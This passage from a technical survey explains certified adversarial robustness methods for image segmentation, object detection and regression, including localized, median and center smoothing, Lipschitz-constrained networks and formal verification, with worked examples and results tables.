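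When both methods can use the same number of copies, SegCertify instead outperforms localized smoothing over most of the range. Localized smoothing needs separate copies for each of the 15 cells, so with 153,600 copies in total, each pixel gets only 10,240 votes. SegCertify can use all 153,600 for every pixel, which raises its largest possible radius from 2.97σ to about 3.72σ. This comparison is fairer for anyone choosing between the methods, because running the network takes nearly all the time. The 153,600 copies took 70 seconds per photograph on a modern graphics processor, while the linear program took 1.8 seconds. On street scenes, the copies took 20 minutes.

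The SegCertify variant and localized smoothing share a small statistical problem. To give every pixel its own radius, Schuchardt and colleagues apply Holm's correction to thresholds chosen after seeing the votes, which the proof of Holm's method does not cover. If two pixels always rank in the same order, one bound can fail with probability α/2 and the other with probability α, so the chance that at least one fails can be up to 1.5α. The Bonferroni correction, which they use for graphs, would avoid this and make the radii only slightly smaller.

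### Models that rely on global context

The street-scene results are much worse than those on photographs. Even with 24 times as many copies as SegCertify, localized smoothing outperforms it only among models too inaccurate to be useful. Schuchardt and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which the experiment does not separate. They trained these models on equal noise instead of localized noise, to save computation. Distance between grid cells may poorly predict which parts of the image DeepLabv3 uses. DeepLabv3 also spaces out its filters to cover more of the image, so it may be less local than U-Net.

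Graph models give better results, even when they use the whole graph. Schuchardt and colleagues tested APPNP, a network that spreads predictions across all of Citeseer but gives more weight to closely connected nodes. They divided the graph into five clusters and deleted more attributes in clusters with weaker links to the node being predicted. Both methods used 500,000 copies in total, so localized smoothing had a fifth as many for each prediction. It still reached average radii up to three times as large against attribute deletions, and accuracy up to seven points higher.

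Part of this gain comes from the localized models' new single-node certificate rather than the shared budget. This certificate uses the average and variance of the network's confidence instead of a count of votes, and it beat the older one even with equal noise everywhere. Results on other tests were less consistent. On Cora-ML, a radius at least 50% larger came with an 8.6-point drop in accuracy. Against attackers who add attributes, a six-layer network did better with ordinary smoothing.

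A localized certificate is still valid for a segmentation model that relies on global context, but it is likely to be weak. If the network relies on the far side of a street to classify a grey patch as road or wall, heavy noise there makes the votes for that patch erratic, and its certificate shrinks or disappears. Limiting the network to one part of the image for each prediction forces the attacker to divide the budget, but it also removes that context. Transformers can use any part of an image, though Schuchardt and colleagues note that in practice they may concentrate on a few parts. Those parts may be far from the pixel, so a grid that adds more noise with distance could add heavy noise to the parts the network relies on. Using a single cell for the whole image avoids this problem, but the method is then SegCertify with a separate radius for each pixel.

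## Bounding how far an output can move, from bounding boxes to whole images

Counting unchanged labels works for a mask because each pixel's label either changes or doesn't. The position of a bounding box's edge is a number, and almost any change to the image will shift it slightly, so a useful certificate for a box limits how far each edge can move.

### Smoothing a single number

Suppose a detector places the left edge of a car at pixel 320 in an image 640 pixels wide. The obvious way to smooth this number is to average the detector's answers over many noisy copies. If every answer must lie between l and u, and the average is g, an attack of ℓ2 size ε can only move the average to somewhere between

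l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ) and l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ε/σ),

where s = (g − l)/(u − l) is the average's position within the range. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the edge could end up anywhere from pixel 48 to pixel 592. The bound is this wide even if every noisy copy put the edge within two pixels of 320. It uses only the average and the range, so it has to allow for a detector that answers 0 on half of the copies and 640 on the other half. It also depends on where the object is. For an edge at pixel 32, the bound runs from 1 to 268, about half as wide.

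Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replaced the average with the median. Let h_p(x) be the p-th percentile of the answers on noisy copies of x, so that the median is h_p with p = ½. For every change δ with ‖δ‖ < ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x),

where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

In the example, a is 7.5% and b is 92.5%. If the predicted edge is at or below pixel 313 in 7.5% of the noisy copies, and at or below pixel 327 in 92.5% of them, the median on any attacked image lies between 313 and 327.

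The proof turns the detector's numerical output into a yes-or-no function that checks whether the output is at most the upper bound, pixel 327. On the original image, this is true for 92.5% of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' bound for vote shares applies to any yes-or-no function, and it guarantees that the share stays at or above 50% under an attack of size 0.36. The median output on the attacked image is therefore at most 327. The lower bound follows in the same way.

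The width of this bound depends on how closely the answers cluster, not on the range of possible answers. Outliers do no harm as long as they make up less than 7.5% of all answers on either side. The percentiles have to come from a sample, which widens the bound slightly. With 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence in each bound, the certificate uses roughly the 100th and 1,900th answers in sorted order, instead of the 150th and 1,850th.

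Averages are not hopeless if one also measures how much the answers vary. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, show that if the answers have variance C, an attack of size ε moves their average by at most

√(C × (exp(ε²/σ²) − 1)).

If the edge positions in the example have a standard deviation of 5 pixels, this bound is 13 pixels, compared with 272 from the range alone. For normally distributed answers with the same spread, the median can move by up to 7 pixels. Zhang and Frank tighten their bound further by estimating how steeply the average changes around the input. If the answers vary linearly with the noise, their bound also drops to 7 pixels.

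They tested this on rotated handwritten digits, where the model predicts the angle and its prediction may move up to 10 degrees from its answer on the clean image. The mean certified radius was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for α-smoothing, an earlier method that discards extreme answers before averaging. For guessing ages from faces, with a tolerance of six years, the mean radius was 2.15, compared with 0.82. These certificates hold with 90% confidence, and only approximately, because the confidence limits for the variance and the slope become exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity. When Zhang and Frank attacked 100 of the digits, they found two for which they could push the prediction beyond the 10-degree tolerance while staying inside the certified radius.

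Median smoothing works well for models that return one score. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) and *FS-IQA* (2025) use it for models that rate image quality, and *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) uses it for watermarks. Object detection is harder because a detector doesn't return a fixed set of numbers.

### Turning a list of boxes into a fixed set of numbers

A typical detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a label and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. It drops the boxes with low scores and then removes near-duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. The length and order of the resulting list vary from one noisy copy of the image to the next. The first box may be a car in one copy and a dog in another, so the median of the first box's left edge across copies is meaningless.

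Chiang and colleagues treat the whole detector as a black box and rearrange its output.

1. Remove the noise from each noisy copy with a denoiser, then run the detector.
2. Sort the boxes into bins by label and by which cell of a 3 × 3 grid contains the centre of the box.
3. Order the boxes within each bin by location.
4. Fill the unused places in each bin with the value infinity, so that every copy gives a list of the same length.
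5. For each place in the list, return the median of each coordinate and use the shifted percentiles as its bounds.

The bins limit the damage from an object that the detector finds only some of the time. Without them, a dog detected in half of the copies pushes every later box down one place in those copies, so the same place in the list can hold different cars in different copies. Binning the boxes by label prevents the dog from shifting the cars' boxes.

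The infinities let the certificate cover boxes that vanish or appear. If a place in the list is empty in more than 7.5% of copies, the upper percentile there is infinite, and the method cannot rule out an attack that deletes the box. If a place is usually empty but holds a box in more than 7.5% of copies, an attack might create one. Sampling tightens both limits to about 5%. The label counts as a fifth number and is certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

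Each box now has an interval for each of its four sides. The method looks for the combination of side positions that gives the lowest IoU with the true box. This combination always consists of interval endpoints, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. If the intervals for two opposite sides overlap, the box could shrink to nothing, so the worst IoU is zero. Chiang and colleagues call a box certifiably correct if its worst IoU is above 0.5.

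Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square, the median box matches it exactly, and each side can move by up to 14 pixels. In the worst case, all four sides move inwards, leaving a box 72 pixels square and an IoU of 0.52. At 15 pixels the IoU is 0.49 and the box fails. A box 20 pixels square already fails at 3 pixels, so small objects need much more stable predictions. Chiang and colleagues bound each coordinate separately, so the check assumes that one attack can push all four sides to their limits at once, which may understate robustness. Schuchardt and colleagues' collective certificates avoid a similar assumption for labels.

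### Certified detection on everyday photographs

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, using the detector YOLOv3 without retraining it. They set σ = 0.25 and used 2,000 noisy copies per image. Their main metric was average precision, which combines precision (the share of returned boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) over a range of objectness thresholds. The ordinary detector scored 49%. Smoothing lowered this to 32%, and the certified score for attacks of size 0.36 was 4.2%.

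The next table shows precision and recall separately, on 500 images with a strict objectness threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, the smoothed detector misses most objects even without an attack. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the maximum number of boxes the detector could return per 100 real objects.

| Attack size | Precision | Recall | Boxes per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
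| No attack | 89.3% | 16.1% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 43 |

For every 100 real objects, the detector finds 16 without an attack, and more than half of those, 9, are certain to survive an attack of size 0.36. Precision falls faster because the certificate must also allow for false boxes. At 0.36 the detector might return as many as 32 boxes, with only 9 guaranteed to be right. A lower objectness threshold doesn't help much. On the full test set of 5,000 images, a threshold of 0.1 raised recall without an attack to 38%, but certified recall reached only 15% and certified precision fell to 10%.

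Most of the method's performance comes from the steps around the median. With no bins, and boxes sorted by objectness score instead of location, the certified score was 1.2%. With the best bins but no denoiser, it was 0.4%. The detector also mattered. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, two other common detectors, were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified scores were 1.7% and 1.5%, evidently because they were less consistent under noise.

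The smoothed detector's true robustness is probably much higher than the certified 4.2%. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it, recall fell by only 1.1%. They used 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might have lowered recall further. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the certified loss comes from a loose bound in the proof.

The other obstacle is that smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies multiplies the computation needed for detection by 2,000. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) still describe certified object detection as at an early stage. They consider median smoothing attractive because it covers both boxes and labels, but hard to use where a detector has to respond quickly. Formal verification needs no noisy copies, but so far it works only for small detectors and simple tasks.

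### Certifying a detector that uses two sensors

When the car ahead turns, the image changes by far more than 0.36. If the turn changes a tenth of the values in a small 64-by-87-pixel image, each by a quarter of the brightness range, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 10, or 40 times σ = 0.25. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends median smoothing to such changes for detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that produces point clouds.

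Their attacker can rotate the car ahead or change its distance, each within a set range, and both sensors record the change. The method divides the range into small steps, for example 0.1 degrees, and smooths the detector separately at each step. An angle between two steps gives an image and a point cloud very close to those at the nearest step, and ordinary median smoothing covers the difference.

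Let M_x be the largest ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest step, and M_p the same for the point cloud. The two sensors can have different noise levels, σ_x and σ_p. The shifted percentiles for the median are then

Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)) and Φ(+√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

With M_x = 0.10, M_p = 0.05 and both noise levels at 0.25, these are the 33rd and 67th percentiles, much closer together than the 7.5th and 92.5th. The final bound for each coordinate is the worst one over all the steps. Finer steps give tighter bounds but take longer. Covering 60 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees, with 1,000 noisy copies per step, requires 600,000 copies.

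Seven numbers define a 3D box: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and one for its rotation. Rotation makes the worst IoU hard to find exactly, so Huang and colleagues bound it from below by dividing a lower bound on the volume the two boxes share by an upper bound on their combined volume. They separately certify that the detector's confidence stays above 0.8, since a system may ignore a box with a lower score.

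They tested four detectors on 62 simulated street scenes. All four detected every unrotated car correctly. The table gives the share of scenes in which each guarantee holds for every rotation up to the stated angle, with 95% confidence.

| Detector | Sensors | Confidence above 0.8, up to 20° | Confidence above 0.8, up to 30° | IoU above 0.5, up to 20° | IoU above 0.5, up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
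| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 50% | 69% | 53% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors with two sensors are more robust, but the table only partly supports this. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the LiDAR detector has the best certified boxes, but its confidence is never certified. FocalsConv, which uses both sensors, has certified confidence in every case, but its boxes are not certified. Only CLOCs has certificates for both confidence and IoU. This is also true when the car moves to any distance between 10 and 15 metres, where CLOCs is certified in 61% of scenes for confidence and 48% for IoU.

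Some of the zero certified shares reflect real failures, and others reflect a loose bound. When Huang and colleagues searched for the worst rotation up to 30 degrees, FocalsConv's IoU fell below 0.5 in every scene. For rotations up to 10 degrees, the search found no failures, but the certified share was still zero.

The certificate also rests on an assumption that Huang and colleagues tested experimentally but did not prove. They assume that the image changes most at the ends of each small step. If some angle in between changed it more, M_x would be too small and the certificate could be wrong. The method also needs the image and point cloud for every step, which a simulator can supply but a car on the road cannot, so it is a test to run before deployment.

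### Smoothing any output that has a distance

Median smoothing needs outputs made of numbers in a fixed order. A generated image fits this description, but limits on individual pixel values do little to show whether the image still looks the same. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing needs only a distance d between two outputs. It runs the model on noisy copies of an input and returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the resulting outputs. A ball of radius R around an output z is the set of all outputs within distance R of z.

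Certifying an attack size ε₁ requires a radius R large enough that the ball of radius R around the clean centre c would still contain more than half of the outputs after any such attack. Each output is either inside this ball or outside it, so Cohen and colleagues' bound gives the share of outputs the ball must contain before the attack.

The proof needs only two balls. Let c′ be the centre that the method returns for the attacked input.

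1. The ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the attacked outputs, by the choice of R.
2. The smallest ball around c′ contains at least half of them, by the definition of c′. Call its radius r.
3. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the balls have some output y in common.
4. By the triangle inequality, d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ R + r.
5. The ball in step 1 also contains at least half of the attacked outputs, so the smallest such ball cannot be larger: r ≤ R.

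The centre therefore moves by at most 2R. As with the median, a few extreme outputs have no effect, and the outputs don't need to be bounded.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for general distances, so it can take far too long. Kumar and Goldstein instead pick the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two outputs in the best ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any output in it covers the rest. The chosen centre therefore needs a radius at most twice the smallest possible. In step 4, r becomes 2r, and the certificate becomes R + 2R = 3R. The method also always returns an output that the model actually produced, which is useful for images because averaging two of them gives a blur.

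Sampling adds a safety margin Δ to the one-half in the proof. The ball around the centre must contain a share

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε₁/σ)

of the clean outputs. For Δ = 0.05 the required shares are:

| Attack size ε₁ | 0.5σ | 1σ | 1.5σ | 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs in the ball | 73% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

For example, the distance between two bounding boxes can be measured as 1 − IoU, also called the Jaccard distance. For an attack half the size of σ, if the ball that contains 73% of the noisy boxes has a radius of 0.1, the certificate is 0.3, so the box on any attacked image has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the clean one. If the radius is 0.2, the guaranteed IoU is 0.4. If the radius is above one third, the certificate exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, because the distance between two boxes is never more than 1.

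Center smoothing's bound includes a factor of three because the method has to work for any distance function. For the car's left edge, with normally distributed answers and a standard deviation of 5 pixels, median smoothing gave a bound of 7 pixels at ε₁ = 1.44σ. Center smoothing gives 27 pixels for the same answers, even with no safety margin. Median smoothing can use the order of numbers to treat the two sides separately in its proof, which avoids the looseness that the triangle inequality adds.

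Some useful distances satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a constant γ:

d(a, c) ≤ γ × (d(a, b) + d(b, c)).

The certificate then becomes γ(1 + 2γ)R. For squared Euclidean distance, γ = 2, which raises the factor from 3 to 10. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes how to replace Gaussian noise with other kinds to handle other attacks, for example to protect a model that reconstructs images against an attacker who alters one patch.

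### Results for boxes, generated pictures and reconstructions

Kumar and Goldstein tested center smoothing on three kinds of output, with 50 random examples for each and 99% confidence. They report the median certificate, so up to half of the examples have a weaker one.

The clearest result is for a ready-made face detector that draws a box around a face. For attacks of size 0.1 to 0.5, with σ set to half the attack size, the median certificate stayed below 0.2, so at least half the images had a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.8 between the clean and attacked boxes. This required very consistent boxes across the noisy copies, because at ε₁ = 2σ the ball must contain 98% of the outputs, or about 99.95% after correcting for the use of 10,000 copies. The radius therefore had to cover nearly the worst of the noisy boxes and still be below 0.07.

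Setting σ equal to the attack size reduced the share of boxes that the ball had to contain, but the certificates were worse because twice as much noise spread the boxes further apart. Reducing the noise helps only up to a point. With 10,000 copies, the method fails for attacks much larger than 2σ because the ball would have to contain more than 100% of the outputs.

The second test used BigGAN, a model that generates a picture from a list of 128 numbers. The attacker changes these numbers by 0.01 to 0.05 in ℓ2 norm to make the model produce a different-looking picture. The test measured distance with LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two pictures and agrees better with human judgement than a comparison of pixels. LPIPS adds up squared differences, so the factor is 10, and the certificates weakened faster than in the other tests as the attack grew. The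 smoothed pictures looked much like the originals.

In the third test, models rebuilt small images from compressed or incomplete data, and the attack sizes ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. The main distance was total variation, which compares how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Two images that differ only in overall brightness have a distance of zero, which the proof permits. Kumar and Goldstein also measured ℓ2 distance, to compare center smoothing with a known bound for averages. At ε₁ = 2σ, that bound is 19 for handwritten digits and 38 for colour photographs, whatever the input. Center smoothing certified smaller distances at every attack size, because it measures how much the outputs vary for a particular input.

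Each example took one to three minutes. Kumar and Goldstein present segmentation as a natural use because one certificate for the whole mask avoids abstentions, but none of the experiments covered it. In Schuchardt and colleagues' later comparison, methods that certify pixels did better.

### When a small distance hides a decisive change

A certificate of this kind is only as meaningful as the distance it bounds. Suppose a mask marks ten pedestrians of equal size. If an attack erases one, the IoU for the pedestrian class is 0.9 and the distance is 0.1. A certificate of 0.3 would allow three of the ten to vanish. Small figures are even less protected. If nine pedestrians cover 10,000 pixels each and a distant child covers 200, erasing the child changes the distance by 0.002, which is smaller than any realistic certificate.

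A different distance can fix part of this problem. The user could compute 1 − IoU separately for each class and take the largest value, which still satisfies the triangle inequality. A class with few pixels then counts as much as the road, and if it disappears, the distance is 1. The user could also define the distance as 0 if two masks contain the same number of pedestrians and 1 if they don't. The certificate then guarantees the number of pedestrians if the certified bound is 0, and is useless otherwise.

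That second choice turns the problem back into one about a single label. The ball has radius 0 only if enough noisy copies agree on the number of pedestrians, and with Δ = 0 the required agreement is exactly Cohen and colleagues' condition for certifying one label. *TrajRS* (2026) applies this approach to models that predict where a pedestrian will walk, certifying a yes-or-no label for whether all the predicted paths stay within a safety threshold of the true one. Other work on path prediction, such as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), averages the predictions instead. The yes-or-no certificate addresses what matters to a driver, but it requires the true path, which is known only for test data.

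No choice of distance can make an unstable prediction stable. If noise hides the distant child in 30% of the copies, a ball with 73% of the outputs must include some masks without the child. A distance that treats her disappearance as decisive gives a radius so large that the certificate guarantees almost nothing, while a distance that ignores it gives a small radius that doesn't guarantee she stays in the mask. Averaging over whole images hides this conflict, and a better distance reveals it without resolving it. Distances such as LPIPS add another difficulty because they are themselves computed by a neural network. The certificate correctly bounds the network's output, but two pictures with a small LPIPS distance could still differ in a detail that a doctor would notice.

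This problem is worse for text. "The bridge is not safe" and "The bridge is safe" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. If the distance counts changed words and 73% of the noisy outputs are within one word of the centre, the certificate allows up to three changed words for an attack of size σ/2, so it doesn't rule out removing the "not". A distance based on meaning might separate the two sentences better, but only if the program that compares them reliably detects negation.

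Kumar and Goldstein name language among the outputs that center smoothing can handle, and they mention speech recognition and image captioning as targets of attacks, but they did not test the method on text. It has some appeal for text because noisy outputs only have to be close to one another, not identical. It is an open question whether transcriptions as varied as those in Olivier and Raj's test would fit into a ball small enough to be useful. The Gaussian version also does not apply directly to written prompts, because they are discrete.

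## Certificates from the network itself: Lipschitz bounds and formal verification

Smoothing gets its guarantee from added noise, so it needs dozens or thousands of runs per image. A guarantee can also come from the network's own weights. Developers can build a network whose output cannot change quickly as its input changes, or take a finished network and compute a set that contains every output an attack could produce. Both approaches work without added noise, and their guarantees hold with certainty.

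### A segmentation network with a known Lipschitz constant

Massena and colleagues adapted DeepLabV3, a fast convolutional network for segmentation, so that no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Brau and colleagues describe the most common way to control this constant, in which training adjusts an unrestricted matrix and a fixed formula converts it into one that stretches no vector. For most of these formulas, the program can store the converted matrix after training, so the constraint adds little or no computation when the network runs.

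The connections between layers also need adjusting. If two branches can each move by a distance d, their sum can move by 2d, so the network divides the sum of N branches by N. When it concatenates N branches instead, it divides by √N. Batch normalisation divides by a standard deviation and can magnify small differences, so Massena and colleagues replaced it with a step that only subtracts the mean.

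These constraints lower accuracy. On Cityscapes, the constrained network trained for accuracy alone reached 92.1% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 0.52, compared with 94.4% and 0.65 for the same design without constraints. The constrained network's margins were also too narrow to certify much, so Massena and colleagues changed the training loss for the certified results to favour wider margins, which lowers accuracy further.

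The method also excludes standard attention layers, the main component of transformers. An attention layer multiplies pairs of input vectors to compute a weight for each, then applies those weights to the input again, so its output contains products of the input with itself. The rate of change of such a function has no upper limit, just as the slope of x² grows with x. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite limit exists for images, but it is likely too large to be useful. Researchers have designed attention layers with a known Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

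### From pixel margins to a certificate for the mask

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the single-label formula gives each pixel a certified radius,

r = margin / (√2 × L),

so changing the pixel's label takes a movement of at least L × r in its scores. Pixels that are already wrong have a radius of zero.

The constant L limits the movement of all the scores in the mask together. An attack of size ε can move the full list of scores by at most Lε. Each pixel has its own scores, so the squared movements add up, and an attack can change a set of pixels only if

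Σ r² ≤ ε²,

where the sum runs over the pixels in the set. Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem, which asks how many items fit within a limited capacity. Knapsack problems can be hard, but here every pixel counts the same, so the cheapest pixels always come first. The program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii until the next one would exceed ε².

Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, and the attacker has a budget of 0.10, or 0.0100 when squared. Changing the first two pixels uses 0.0025 and 0.0036 of the squared budget, or 0.0061 together. Changing the third as well would raise the total to 0.0125, so at most two pixels can change. Checking each pixel separately would give a bound of three, or four if an attack exactly equal to the radius counts as a success.

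SegCertify also gives each pixel a plain ball as its certificate, but it cannot make this saving because its proof limits each pixel's vote share separately and does not rule out an attack that lowers all of them at the maximum rate at once. Here the shared budget comes from the joint limit on the scores, so the argument requires no information about which part of the image each pixel depends on.

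The same sorted list gives the budget needed to cause a stated amount of damage. The smallest attack that could change n pixels has size at least

√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²),

where r₁ is the smallest radius. For accuracy to fall below a share γ of N pixels, n must be the smallest whole number above (1 − γ)N. Massena and colleagues' formula uses γN instead, which is correct when γ is an error rate but not when it is an accuracy. To push the accuracy of the four pixels below 75%, an attacker needs two errors, and the certified budget is √0.0061, or about 0.078. The printed formula requires three errors and gives 0.112, a larger guarantee than the proof supports. None of the results below depends on this formula for accuracy.

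### Missed objects and IoU

The program bounds the false negative rate by running the same calculation on only the pixels that truly belong to the object. If at most p of these n pixels can be wrong, the rate is at most p/n.

IoU is more complicated because an attacker can lower it in two ways. The attack can remove pixels from the object or add false ones elsewhere. If a class truly covers n pixels, and the attacked mask misses p of them and wrongly adds q others, the IoU is

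(n − p) / (n + q).

Removing an object pixel means overcoming the object score's lead over the next-highest score. Adding a false pixel means overcoming the lead of that pixel's top score over its object score. For every possible p, the program removes the object pixels with the smallest leads first, then uses the remaining budget to add the false pixels with the smallest leads. It keeps the lowest IoU it finds.

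For example, a pedestrian might cover 100 pixels with a radius of 0.01 each, surrounded by road pixels that would each change to "pedestrian" at 0.005. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker could remove 25 pedestrian pixels and lower the IoU to 0.75. Attacking only the road pixels would add 100 false pixels and lower it to 0.50.

On Cityscapes, the resulting bounds for the person class are weak. The IoU was 0.47 without an attack, while the certified minimum was 0.32 at a budget of 0.01, 0.11 at 0.05 and 0.04 at 0.10. The bounds for polyps are also weak on average, with a certified false negative rate of 61% at a budget of 0.1, but they vary widely between images. In one example, a smaller network missed 1% of a polyp's pixels without an attack, and the certificate guaranteed that it would miss at most 14% at a budget of 0.25.

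### Comparison with SegCertify

Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They ran SegCertify with an unconstrained network trained on noise and chose the best noise level for each number of copies.

| Budget | Method | Forward passes | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
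| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

The gap at 0.10 is larger than it looks, because a certificate for 0.17 also covers every smaller attack. With 120 copies, SegCertify therefore certifies at least 84.84% at 0.10 too, three points more than the Lipschitz network.

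The 600-fold difference in speed is partly due to how SegCertify is programmed. Processing 60 extra copies adds three seconds, which suggests that running the network on 120 copies takes only about six. If a better program avoided most of the remaining time, the Lipschitz network would still be about 60 times faster, a difference that matters in driving and surgery.

The two accuracy figures also describe different guarantees. SegCertify identifies particular pixels that keep their labels, with an error probability of at most 0.1% per image. The Lipschitz certificate has no error probability, but it guarantees only a minimum number of correct pixels, not which ones. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.17 lets the attacker change another 4.46% of the image, or about 47,000 pixels. The squared budget grows by only 0.0189, which spread over those pixels gives a typical radius of about 0.0006.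 Certifying pixels individually at a budget of 0.10 would therefore certify almost none of them. If a pedestrian's pixels have similar radii, the bound allows an attacker with that budget to change about 25,000 of them at once, enough to erase a large figure, while overall accuracy stays above 80%.

SegCertify's higher accuracy could come from a tighter proof or from a better network. To separate these explanations, Massena and colleagues ran both methods on the same Lipschitz network, with 128 by 128 pixel pet photographs and a budget of 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 copies to do better than the Lipschitz certificate, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that its advantage on street scenes, where it used only 80 or 120 copies, came mostly from the unconstrained network.

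They also attacked 500 of the pet photographs with three methods designed for segmentation, keeping the most damaging result for each image. Accuracy under attack stayed above the certified minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Part of the gap may come from attacks that missed the worst case. The certificate is also cautious. It assumes that an attacker can move the scores of exactly the weakest pixels, at the maximum rate and without wasting any movement on other scores, but often no change to the image can do this.

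### Propagating sets through a network

Formal verification can certify networks that were not designed to be certifiable. It starts with the set of all images the attacker could submit and calculates, layer by layer, a set that contains every possible output. If a pixel's label has the highest score everywhere in the final set, no allowed attack can change that label.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. It is fast but ignores how values depend on one another. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the score for road is 3x, and the score for car is 2.5x. Road always scores higher, but its interval of 1.2 to 1.8 overlaps the interval of 1.0 to 1.5 for car, so the method cannot certify the label. CROWN, a more precise method, bounds each value by linear functions of the input. It can subtract the two scores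 before substituting the range of x, and the difference is 0.5x, which is at least 0.2.

Star sets also track these relationships. For images, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes a star set as a central image plus a weighted sum of other images, with limits on the weights. A convolution can process each of these images separately, so this step adds no error.

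Nonlinear layers cause the difficulty. ReLU layers, for example, replace negative values with zero. If a unit's input may be either positive or negative, an exact method must split the set and treat the two cases separately. Twenty such units can produce about a million sets. Approximate methods keep one larger set, but the extra outputs it allows can accumulate from layer to layer until every label looks uncertain. According to *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool of that name, ReLU and max-pooling layers take up most of the computation time for convolutional networks.

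Tran and colleagues extended star sets to segmentation networks in 2021, using a looser approximation to save time. For each pixel, the final set gives a range for the score of every class. The pixel is robust if the original label's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, and its robustness is unknown if the ranges overlap. Massena and colleagues describe this line of work as limited to toy datasets, such as images of handwritten digits. A full street scene with 19 classes has about 40 million scores to bound, and the input set has a dimension for every pixel value the attacker can change.

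### Verifying a runway detector

A detector that returns one box outputs only four numbers, so it is easier to verify. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) applied verification to a network that locates a runway from a landing aircraft. Their method, IBP IoU, uses existing tools to find an interval for each side of the box, then computes the lowest possible IoU with the true box. As in median smoothing, the worst box has every side at an end of its interval, so the method needs to check only 16 boxes.

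The obvious alternative, applying interval arithmetic to each step of the IoU formula, gives too loose a bound. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and each predicted side lies within 10 pixels of its correct position. The worst possible prediction is a box 80 pixels square, with an IoU of 0.64. Interval arithmetic instead combines the smallest possible overlap, 6,400 pixels, with the largest possible predicted box, 14,400 pixels. This makes the union 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000 pixels and the bound only 0.36, even though no single box can have both that overlap and that area.

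Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested both calculations on 256-by-256-pixel synthetic runway images. The attacker could change every pixel value by up to a stated limit, and a box passed if its IoU was certain to stay at 0.5 or above. They computed the intervals for both rows with CROWN.

| Limit per pixel value | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes certified with interval arithmetic | 25% | 3% | 0% |
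| Boxes certified with the exact worst IoU | 97% | 75% | 28% |

When plain interval bound propagation replaced CROWN, neither calculation certified any boxes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, even the largest limit is about a fifth of one brightness step. But changing every value in an image of this size by 0.0004 produces a total change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.18, close to the larger budget in the street-scene tests.

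The method tolerates much larger changes when they are uniform. If the attacker can only brighten or darken the whole image, the method certifies 67% of boxes at a limit of 0.008. In a simulated landing, boxes were less stable when the aircraft was far away. At one distant position, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34.

These networks have only three convolutional layers and always return one box. The method does not yet cover standard detectors, which propose many boxes and then remove near-duplicates.

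### How far verification scales

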